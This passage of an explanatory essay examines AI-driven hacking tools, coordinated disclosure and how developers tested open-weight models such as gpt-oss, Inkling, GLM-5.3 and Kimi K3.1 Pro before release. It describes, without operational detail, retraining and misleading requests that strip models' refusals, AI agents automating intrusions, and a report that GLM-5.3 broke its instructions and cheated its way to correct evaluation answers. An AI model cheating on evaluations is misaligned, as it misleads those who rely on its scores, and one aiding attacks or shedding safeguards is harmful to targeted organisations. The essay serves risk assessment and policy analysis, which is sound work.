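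**Later attacks.** Stronger evidence about CyberStrikeAI came in the autumn, when the security company TrendAI examined an exposed server. Someone had used the tool there to divide an operation among 44 AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the server held reports that the tool had produced, all in the same format, on at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI described the work as "validation activity", so 19 is the number of targets, not of confirmed break-ins.

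In November, Kaspersky described attacks on educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI after breaking in and went on to take full control of the network, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). This is much firmer evidence of harm than the FortiGate case, because Kaspersky identified what the tool did during a successful attack.

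On 1 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a guide to defending against such tools, naming both HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. By November it had responded to numerous incidents, many involving a newer tool called ARTEX. CISA concluded that these tools do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target, but let them work faster and reach more organisations (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*). A defender of publication can fairly point out that the victims should already have fixed these weaknesses. But an organisation that was safe only because attackers had no time to target it is worse off when a program can target thousands.

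It is less clear how much these tools help beginners. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes ARTEX as automating hacking even for people with minimal computer skills. Italy's cybersecurity agency has warned that such tools greatly strengthen inexperienced attackers. But Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals were still working out how to run them. On Russian-language forums, people were asking for tutors and offering to work for free in order to learn. Gray expects a greater change if someone sells the tools as a ready-made service.

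### Withdrawing a tool after publication

The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026, about half a year after Team Cymru's findings became public. On 26 November ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version because attackers were using it, and restricted a more advanced closed edition to verified companies. The withdrawal also benefited ThreatBook by removing a free competitor to its own product. By then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks, some of which stayed online.

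ARTEX's developer removed the tool from GitHub on 8 October, after security companies linked it to attacks by government-aligned groups. Somebody published an English translation the same day. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), researchers later counted 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which only 831 had appeared before the removal.

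The count includes many researchers and testers, and a page that moved to a new address counts twice. The increase also doesn't show that the removal made ARTEX more popular, since news of the attacks would have attracted users anyway. It does show that removing the original didn't stop the tool from spreading, so a developer who has doubts about such a tool needs to act on them before publishing it.

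### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers use a well-tested compromise between secrecy and immediate publication called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a patch, and the finder publishes the details after an agreed period or a set deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they meet that deadline, the team usually waits 30 days after the patch's release before publishing, so that users have time to install it.

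For example, a researcher reports a flaw on 1 March. If the vendor releases a patch on 10 April, the researcher publishes the details on 10 May. If the vendor does nothing, the researcher publishes them on 30 May. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and the private period gives users a chance to protect themselves before most attackers know about the flaw. But if the vendor is slow, its users are exposed through no fault of their own.

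Reporting a flaw to the vendor worked much as intended in a case from Google's May report. Google found that criminals were preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration program, using code that Google believes they developed with AI. The flaw was in one program, and a single vendor could repair it. Google told the vendor and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

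An AI hacking tool presents a different problem:

| | Flaw in one product | AI hacking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a warning | The vendor, then its users | The owner of every system the tool could break into |
| What they can do | Install one patch | Correct passwords, settings and many separate flaws |
| How the danger changes | It falls as users install the patch | It can rise again when someone connects a better model |
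| Whom a deadline presses to act | A known company | Nobody in particular |

Vendors can coordinate a fix even when no single company is responsible for it. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The flaw affected products from many companies, which prepared their patches in secret and released them together on 8 July. The details leaked about two weeks later, and Metasploit soon included an exploit, but many networks had installed the patch by then. However, those companies were all repairing the same flaw, and each knew what its patch had to do.

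No such patch existed for the FortiGate owners. They needed stronger passwords and a second check at login. Security staff had recommended both for years. The owners would have learned little from ninety days' notice of CyberStrikeAI, and Rescorla's study of servers suggests that many would have waited for an attack before acting.

Parts of the method can still help the builder of an AI tool. If someone finds a flaw in the tool itself, such as the one that let a website take over OpenClaw, ordinary disclosure works well because the tool has a maintainer who can fix the flaw. Before releasing a hacking tool, its builder can also run it on copies of popular products and report each flaw it finds to the vendor. This removes some of the easiest targets, but only those the tool can find with the models available at the time.

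A builder can also give advance copies to people who protect many systems at once, as some companies do in defender-first windows for new models. Security companies could learn to recognise the tool's behaviour, which tends to stay the same when somebody copies and renames it, and companies that host AI models could learn to detect and refuse its requests. But those hosts cannot refuse requests from users who connect the tool to an open-weight model with strong attack abilities, such as GLM-5.3, and run it themselves.

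A builder who delays release still has to decide when to publish the tool. If the builder sets a fixed date, the tool comes out whether or not anyone has prepared. If the builder waits until defences are good enough, the tool may never come out, because no one has a duty to build those defences and people who dislike the tool have a reason to delay. A fixed date makes more sense for a tool that adds only a little to what attackers already have. Where the likely damage is severe and no repair is in sight, a fixed date offers no protection, and the builder has a stronger reason not to publish at all.

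## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing open models before release

A builder who wants to know how much damage a release could do has to test the tool before publishing it. Open weights make this harder because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, so the builder also has to test what other people might turn it into. Two American companies have described how they did this: OpenAI, which released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab, which released Inkling in July 2026.

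### The question OpenAI asked

gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open language model in over five years. It came in two sizes. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre graphics chip, while the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

Developers of open models had mostly estimated the danger by counting how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI objected that these counts describe only the model as released, which a determined attacker will change. To find out how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss, they retrained it for harmful uses themselves. OpenAI did not publish the retrained versions.

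The imaginary adversary had technical skill, good equipment, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Someone able to do that would have little need of gpt-oss. One part of the retraining taught the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. The other part was meant to make it as capable as possible in biology or in computer hacking.

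OpenAI judged the results against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an adversary could bring the model up to High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question. OpenAI also answered no to the second, and both answers contributed to its decision to release the model.

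### What the tests found

For biology, OpenAI compared the models with scientists on several tests:

| What the test measures | Experts' score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% on average | All above |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the middle expert, 54% for the experts' consensus | All below both |
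| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | All below |

The models had a lot of knowledge but were worse than experts at diagnosing failed laboratory procedures, a task a novice would need help with. The retrained gpt-oss also scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on nearly every biology test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 below High.

The comparison with o3 offers only limited reassurance, because o3 was itself close to the limit. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that o3 had beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except the one on published procedures. A great deal therefore depended on that result. OpenAI responded by training gpt-oss on more material of this kind and adding the test on unpublished procedures.

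OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. In its own tests, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found the retrained model about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's. OpenAI had not retrained the Chinese models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

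Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's staff trained it on 264 practice challenges, but it still scored below o3 on professional-level ones. Without help, none of the models completed any of five simulated attacks on a network. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer.

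The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. Developers of agents work hard to fix these weaknesses for commercial reasons, so the result for gpt-oss is a poor guide to how later models will perform.

### What outsiders could check

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

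In its review, METR could only recommend steps that OpenAI could take within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether to publish the weights. METR also did not assess what would happen if someone with more money than the hypothetical adversary improved the model, such as a biology start-up that retrained it for legitimate research and then published the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to show OpenAI its account before publishing. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, but this did not change METR's conclusions.

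METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which a model counts as High. Outsiders could see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology internally in advance, and that the final judgement also considers other evidence. METR suggested publishing the thresholds, or at least showing them to outside reviewers before the tests begin.

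Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that after gpt-oss was released, people posted hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. OpenAI had been right to assume this would happen and to test the model without its refusals.

### Inkling: is the model safe, and is the world ready?

Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026. Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Inkling handles text, images and sound and has 975 billion parameters. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, or four to eight of the most powerful chips. People without such hardware can use the model through hosting companies.

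Two weeks later, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) said that a release should depend on the model and on the world it enters. The company asks what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. It also asks whether the world's defences are ready, for example whether organisations can repair their systems early and catch attacks in progress.

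A company that considers the world's defences could be right to hold a model back one year and publish the same model the next, because banks and hospitals have become harder to attack. But defenders need access to capable models to prepare, and wider access also reaches attackers. Thinking Machines proposes to handle this by releasing models in stages. It would start with options such as monitored hosted access, retraining on its own servers and access for vetted defenders, and open up further only when the evidence supports it. The stages have to be short, because a defence built around an old model may not work against a new one.

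Inkling itself hardly went through such stages. Outside testers had early access, and Thinking Machines previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on 15 July but finished testing it before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Those weights came out on 30 July. The company reasoned that neither model was among the most capable, so it mainly needed to know whether they would add materially to the risk from existing open models. If they added nothing, the world would not need to prepare any further for their release.

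The company tested the models in three ways:

- Its own staff tested knowledge of weapons and hacking, behaviour as an agent, and responses to harmful requests in 17 languages and in text, images and sound.
- Four outside organisations tested the first model, Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage.
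- A retraining study, similar in purpose to OpenAI's, looked for the worst the models could do.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 78% on a test of harmful requests, the best result among the six open models listed, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36%. Wallace and colleagues considered this kind of measure inadequate. Thinking Machines also tested versions with refusals suppressed, but the model card reports only the company's conclusion about them, without scores.

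The model card reports that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or made indirectly. It recommends that companies add filters around the model, which would protect their customers but not stop an attacker.

### Can a developer remove only the dangerous abilities?

Thinking Machines also wants to find out whether a model can lack dangerous abilities and still be good at everything else, which it calls an active research question. If so, a company could publish a strong model without waiting for the world to prepare. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's retraining service to study this and other safety problems.

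The most promising method is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous biological material from the data. The resulting models resisted harmful retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering out individual tokens removes a chosen ability more effectively as models get larger. Moonshot later left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

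OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. It had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. OpenAI found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its closed model o4-mini, which was trained on the full collections. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, found this hard to reconcile with the positive results and called for more public research.

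The results may conflict less than they seem to, because a model can learn a good deal from half of a large collection, and because OpenAI compared two models that differed in more than their data. But filtering has a more basic problem in biology and hacking, where much of the knowledge that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful. Thinking Machines hopes that some skills, such as detecting an intruder or making a system harder to break into, help defenders much more than attackers. It suggests training a model in those skills and then measuring how much each side gains.

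### Many small steps

Both companies relied on marginal risk, and Thinking Machines did so almost entirely. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some test, and a model scoring 60 would enable a novice to do serious harm. If five companies in turn release models that each beat the previous best by 4 points, each can truthfully report that it added little, but the fifth model will have reached the score at which a novice could do serious harm.

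OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before it had finished testing. It added them to the comparison and concluded that, with these models already public, gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Özcan and colleagues call this kind of standard "a moving target" that is tied to internal rules and has no external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

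A company can reply that it is responsible only for the difference its own release makes. This is a good reason to publish a model that adds nothing, but a weaker one for publishing a model that adds a little, because a competitor may then cite that model to justify going further.

The better reply is to combine the comparison with a fixed limit. In the example, a rule against releasing any model that scores above 55 would stop the fourth company, whose model scores 56, however small the increase. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels and recommended considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High level is such a limit, which makes its rule stronger than a comparison alone. But if a company does not publish its limit, outsiders cannot tell whether the company keeps to it or later raises it. A fixed limit also works only if the other companies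 respect it.

### Brooks: too much caution

The policy researcher Ben Brooks makes nearly the opposite complaint in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He observes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, and that two days later the company released GPT-5, one of the best closed models. Meta, which had long championed open models, had delayed its largest one and cited new safety concerns about its most capable systems. Brooks sees a consensus forming that companies should publish only models that lag behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day).

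He thinks this consensus would lead to "digital feudalism", in which everyone else rents essential technology from a few companies, without the scrutiny and privacy that open weights allow. He accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. But others besides developers can also help prevent misuse. Banks can block payments, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious customers. He would therefore permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less drastic measures could not reduce.

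Brooks is right that caution has downsides and that vague fear should not be enough to justify it, but his description of gpt-oss is incomplete. OpenAI used o3 as a reference because it had already judged o3 to be below High, not because it had a rule that open models must stay behind closed ones. Under the same test, OpenAI could publish a model that led the field, provided it was not dangerous.

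His demand for confident evidence is harder to defend, because a company can correct an unnecessary delay but not a premature release. Clear evidence may also never be available before release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

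Some of Brooks's evidence is also out of date. In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Anthropic reported that by April 2026 its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. This strengthens the case for caution about hacking but does not settle it for biology, manipulation or other risks.

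Brooks and his opponents disagree less in practice than they seem to. He would accept a rule requiring developers of the most capable models to have them tested by outsiders before release, share the findings with a government institute and document the reasons for their decision. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily. Brooks and his opponents still disagree, mainly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

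### Proposed criteria for release

Several groups have tried to write rules that would apply to every company. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that would allow a model to be released more openly once it has been shown to be safe. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, is more detailed. In it, Tse and colleagues recommend considering together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after the worst plausible retraining, and how well society can withstand the harm. They then sort models into three zones.

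| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others alter | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, or limits access to approved users |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspends or postpones release |

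Identity checks and request filters can contain a yellow risk only while the model is hosted, so Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for dangerous abilities in open models than in hosted ones. To address the problem of many small steps, they also ask developers to review periodically whether successive releases have changed the appropriate threshold.

The framework would allow both gpt-oss and Inkling into the green zone if one accepts the companies' findings. Others could still dispute those findings, because the sorting rests on an overall judgement instead of a test score. Two companies could study the same model and honestly put it in different zones. The framework allows for such disagreement, which makes it more useful as a list of things to consider than as a common rule.

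Companies could reduce such disputes by stating before the tests which adversaries they are worried about. Zhang proposes describing each adversary by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model might be harmless in the hands of an amateur with a weekend but dangerous in the hands of a funded team with a year. If a company writes down its assumptions first, it cannot quietly choose a weaker adversary after seeing the results.

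### What a lone developer could afford

A lone developer could not repeat OpenAI's study. OpenAI assumed an adversary with a budget in the millions, and it recruited 19 scientists for one of the comparisons with experts and 12 for another. Tse and colleagues do not expect this of everyone and recommend simpler tests for models well below the frontier.

Most individuals also don't train a model from scratch. They retrain an existing open model or build a tool around one, so they can often test just what they have added. Suppose a developer has written a hacking agent and tests it on 40 public practice challenges, 12 of which an ordinary coding agent can solve with the same model. If the new agent solves 13, it adds little, but if it solves 26, it may get people past a step that used to stop them, and the developer should get advice before publishing. The test takes some computing time and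 perhaps a few days' work. It should use the strongest model that people can connect to the agent, with refusals removed if that model is open.

Other steps take even less effort. The developer can write down who might misuse the tool and what they can already do without it, set a limit before running the tests, and give the tool to a few trusted users first. The developer can also write a page describing the tests and known dangers in an afternoon, and free filters such as Llama Guard can at least protect ordinary users.

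Biology is the main exception. An individual can run public question sets, but these mostly measure knowledge, and OpenAI's results show that a model can score well on knowledge while failing at laboratory problems. A developer who has deliberately made a model better at laboratory problems needs help from specialists, and should keep the weights private until those specialists have examined the model.

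## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: strong open models and the removal of one capability

OpenAI and Thinking Machines could each argue that their open models added little to what people could already download. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, could not argue this about GLM-5.3, which was better at attacking software than any earlier open model. Z.ai announced the model in August 2026 and published its weights later that month. In October, another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, tried to publish a strong general model with less of this ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking material from its training data.

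### Z.ai's short delay

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. All of the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on particular tasks. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, because it had let the model practise security tasks to get better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

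Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners had access in the meantime. The weights came out in late August under terms close to the very permissive MIT licence, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered while they use the companies' most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

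Two weeks is long enough to test a model and for a few partners to use it to find software flaws. But it leaves very little time to fix them, judging by how slowly administrators patched their servers in Rescorla's study of the OpenSSL flaw.

Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, the download includes only the trained refusals.

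To justify publishing GLM-5.3, the company presented it as a challenge to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with trusted defenders since April, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. This argument is serious because a volunteer who maintains a free library may not be on a company's list of trusted partners, even though thousands of products depend on the library.

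### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports the company's own tests of the model. It concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledges that defenders could also benefit.

In one test, ExploitBench, a model must build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The other test had 100 tasks in which the model had to take control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Anthropic interprets this as crossing a threshold.

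These numbers are small enough that the difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be chance, as could the difference between 4% and zero. Two sessions with Anthropic's researchers make the conclusion more convincing. In one, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

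The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published a more reserved assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far but put it about four months behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, it scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the best American model at 100%. These scores do not contradict Anthropic's, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American model it had tested, while Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which was by then five months old.

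Anthropic's findings about the safeguards are harder to dispute. GLM-5.3 refuses when openly asked to attack a critical system. Anthropic's staff tried three ways around the refusals in a simulated setting, and they worked in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. The least effective needed only a misleading request, while the most effective required changing the weights, which users can't do with a hosted model. After this change, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did as well as before on science questions. The work cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. Other people had posted altered versions online within days of the release.

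Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" and did not mention the two-week delay. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, thinks both companies may be right, because Z.ai did add refusals and other people could remove them. GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop, but Vonk says an attacker who once needed a place in a programme for vetted defenders to get this ability now needs only the money to rent hardware.

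The report ended with a request that governments test the models that follow GLM-5.3. Testing would give officials early warning but, unlike a ban, would not stop a company from publishing.

By 6 October nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It counts against the most alarming predictions, but six weeks is a short time, and evidence linking an attack to the model would be hard to find. Google could report that a Chinese group was using Gemini to plan attacks because the requests went through Google's servers. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines leaves no such record with Z.ai.

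The security company Irregular also tested the model in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed multi-stage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. A high test score can therefore partly reflect rule-breaking. Evaluators have to check for this before they treat the score as a measure of skill, though an attacker may not care about the difference.

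### Huang, Amodei and their companies' interests

The argument over open models began before GLM-5.3. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering whether to ban US companies from using Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted an open letter supporting open weights, and Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies signed it.

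Huang wants the United States to develop more open models of its own. Supporters cite local control and lower cost, but Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument is that open models stop power from concentrating in a few hands, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *When guardrails go wrong* adds that openness makes technology safer, and accuses the makers of closed models of lobbying to hold back competitors.

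Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights, so he thinks a protectionist ban would not help.

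Amodei's position leaves a difficult question about open models that do have dangerous capabilities, and GLM-5.3 made it urgent less than three weeks later. Some of the companies that signed the letter were uneasy too. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

Both men's companies stand to gain from their positions. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it benefits when thousands of organisations run their own models, whoever made them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Z.ai also has an interest, because a free model with record scores attracts customers to its paid service. These interests are a reason to check each company's claims, but they don't show that anybody is wrong. CAISI, which sells no models, has confirmed part of Anthropic's claims. Huang's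 case for open models in general is compatible with Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3, because most open models cannot do what GLM-5.3 can.

### How Moonshot trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It met that deadline, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the original training and the final tuning, and to some security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises and is rewarded for success. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

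It measured the effect with an internal test of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material (not released) | 90.5% |
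| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The score for Kimi K3 comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3 and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the filtering, so Moonshot removed about a sixth of the improvement.

An attacker can also make up for some of the lost capability by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would succeed in about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered one in about 54%. Five attempts with the released model would be more likely to produce at least one success than three attempts with the unfiltered one. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they cost an attacker little.

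The released model seems to have lost little general ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% for it, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot chose the test conditions, however. The comparison with and without the security material also covers only exploits, so it does not show whether the unfiltered version would have been slightly better at programming.

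Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters. The company argued that K3.1 Pro lagged behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking code nobody has reviewed for years. It wants such abilities to spread gradually.

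This is another rule that measures marginal risk against a baseline that changes over time, in this case the closed models. The comparison also leaves out that a closed model's provider can suspend an attacker's account, so a somewhat weaker model that anybody can download may be more useful to a criminal than a closed one.

### Why the model kept most of the skill

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't remove its dangerous knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the developer instead left the dangerous material out of the training data, the attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes data, expertise and usually much more computing power.

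Experiments with other subjects have given much better results than Moonshot's. The *Deep Ignorance* models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained without hazardous biology, resisted harmful retraining more than ten times as well as models with existing protections added after training. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they filtered individual medical tokens out of the training data, their largest models were only as good at medicine as models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power.

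The same method achieved so little for Kimi partly because Moonshot began filtering late. The company built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and filtered only the mid-training and reinforcement learning data, so the model kept whatever the base had already learned about security. The biology and medicine experiments, by contrast, filtered the data from the beginning.

Hacking is also closer to ordinary programming than weapons biology is to ordinary biology. A programmer who repairs a crash has to work out which input caused it and what was in memory at the time. Someone writing an exploit does much of the same work, then uses the flaw instead of fixing it. A developer who removes every article about exploits from the training data still leaves millions of examples of people finding bugs. By contrast, general skill in biology isn't enough to work out a particular laboratory procedure.

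A strong agent can also learn while it works. It can read the source code, run the program, see why an attempt failed and revise the attempt. The *Deep Ignorance* models had never learned hazardous information, but they could use it when someone gave it to them. Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint. An attacker could also let the model search the web for published descriptions of similar flaws.

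Finally, someone could train the removed skill back in. Exploits suit this kind of training because a computer can check whether one worked. OpenAI's attempt to retrain gpt-oss with practice challenges made little difference, so retraining may not work. But Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests with post-training alone. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, so few criminals could afford to retrain it, though a state could.

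Filtering is still worthwhile for hacking if it only slightly reduces general ability, since it makes the weakest attackers somewhat less effective. But it isn't a good reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. The method looks much more promising for biology, although the success so far has been with small models. Moonshot usefully published scores from before and after the filtering, so other people can see how modest the effect was.

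### How far open models trail closed ones

Moonshot's rule and many arguments about whether restrictions can work depend on how far open models trail closed ones. Closed models still lead, and in October 2026 they held the top eight places in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Several organisations have measured the gap in months, by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) both did this for GLM-5.2 in July. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September, and the research organisation Epoch AI has also estimated the gap for that model (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

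| Open model | Ability | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | CAISI | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

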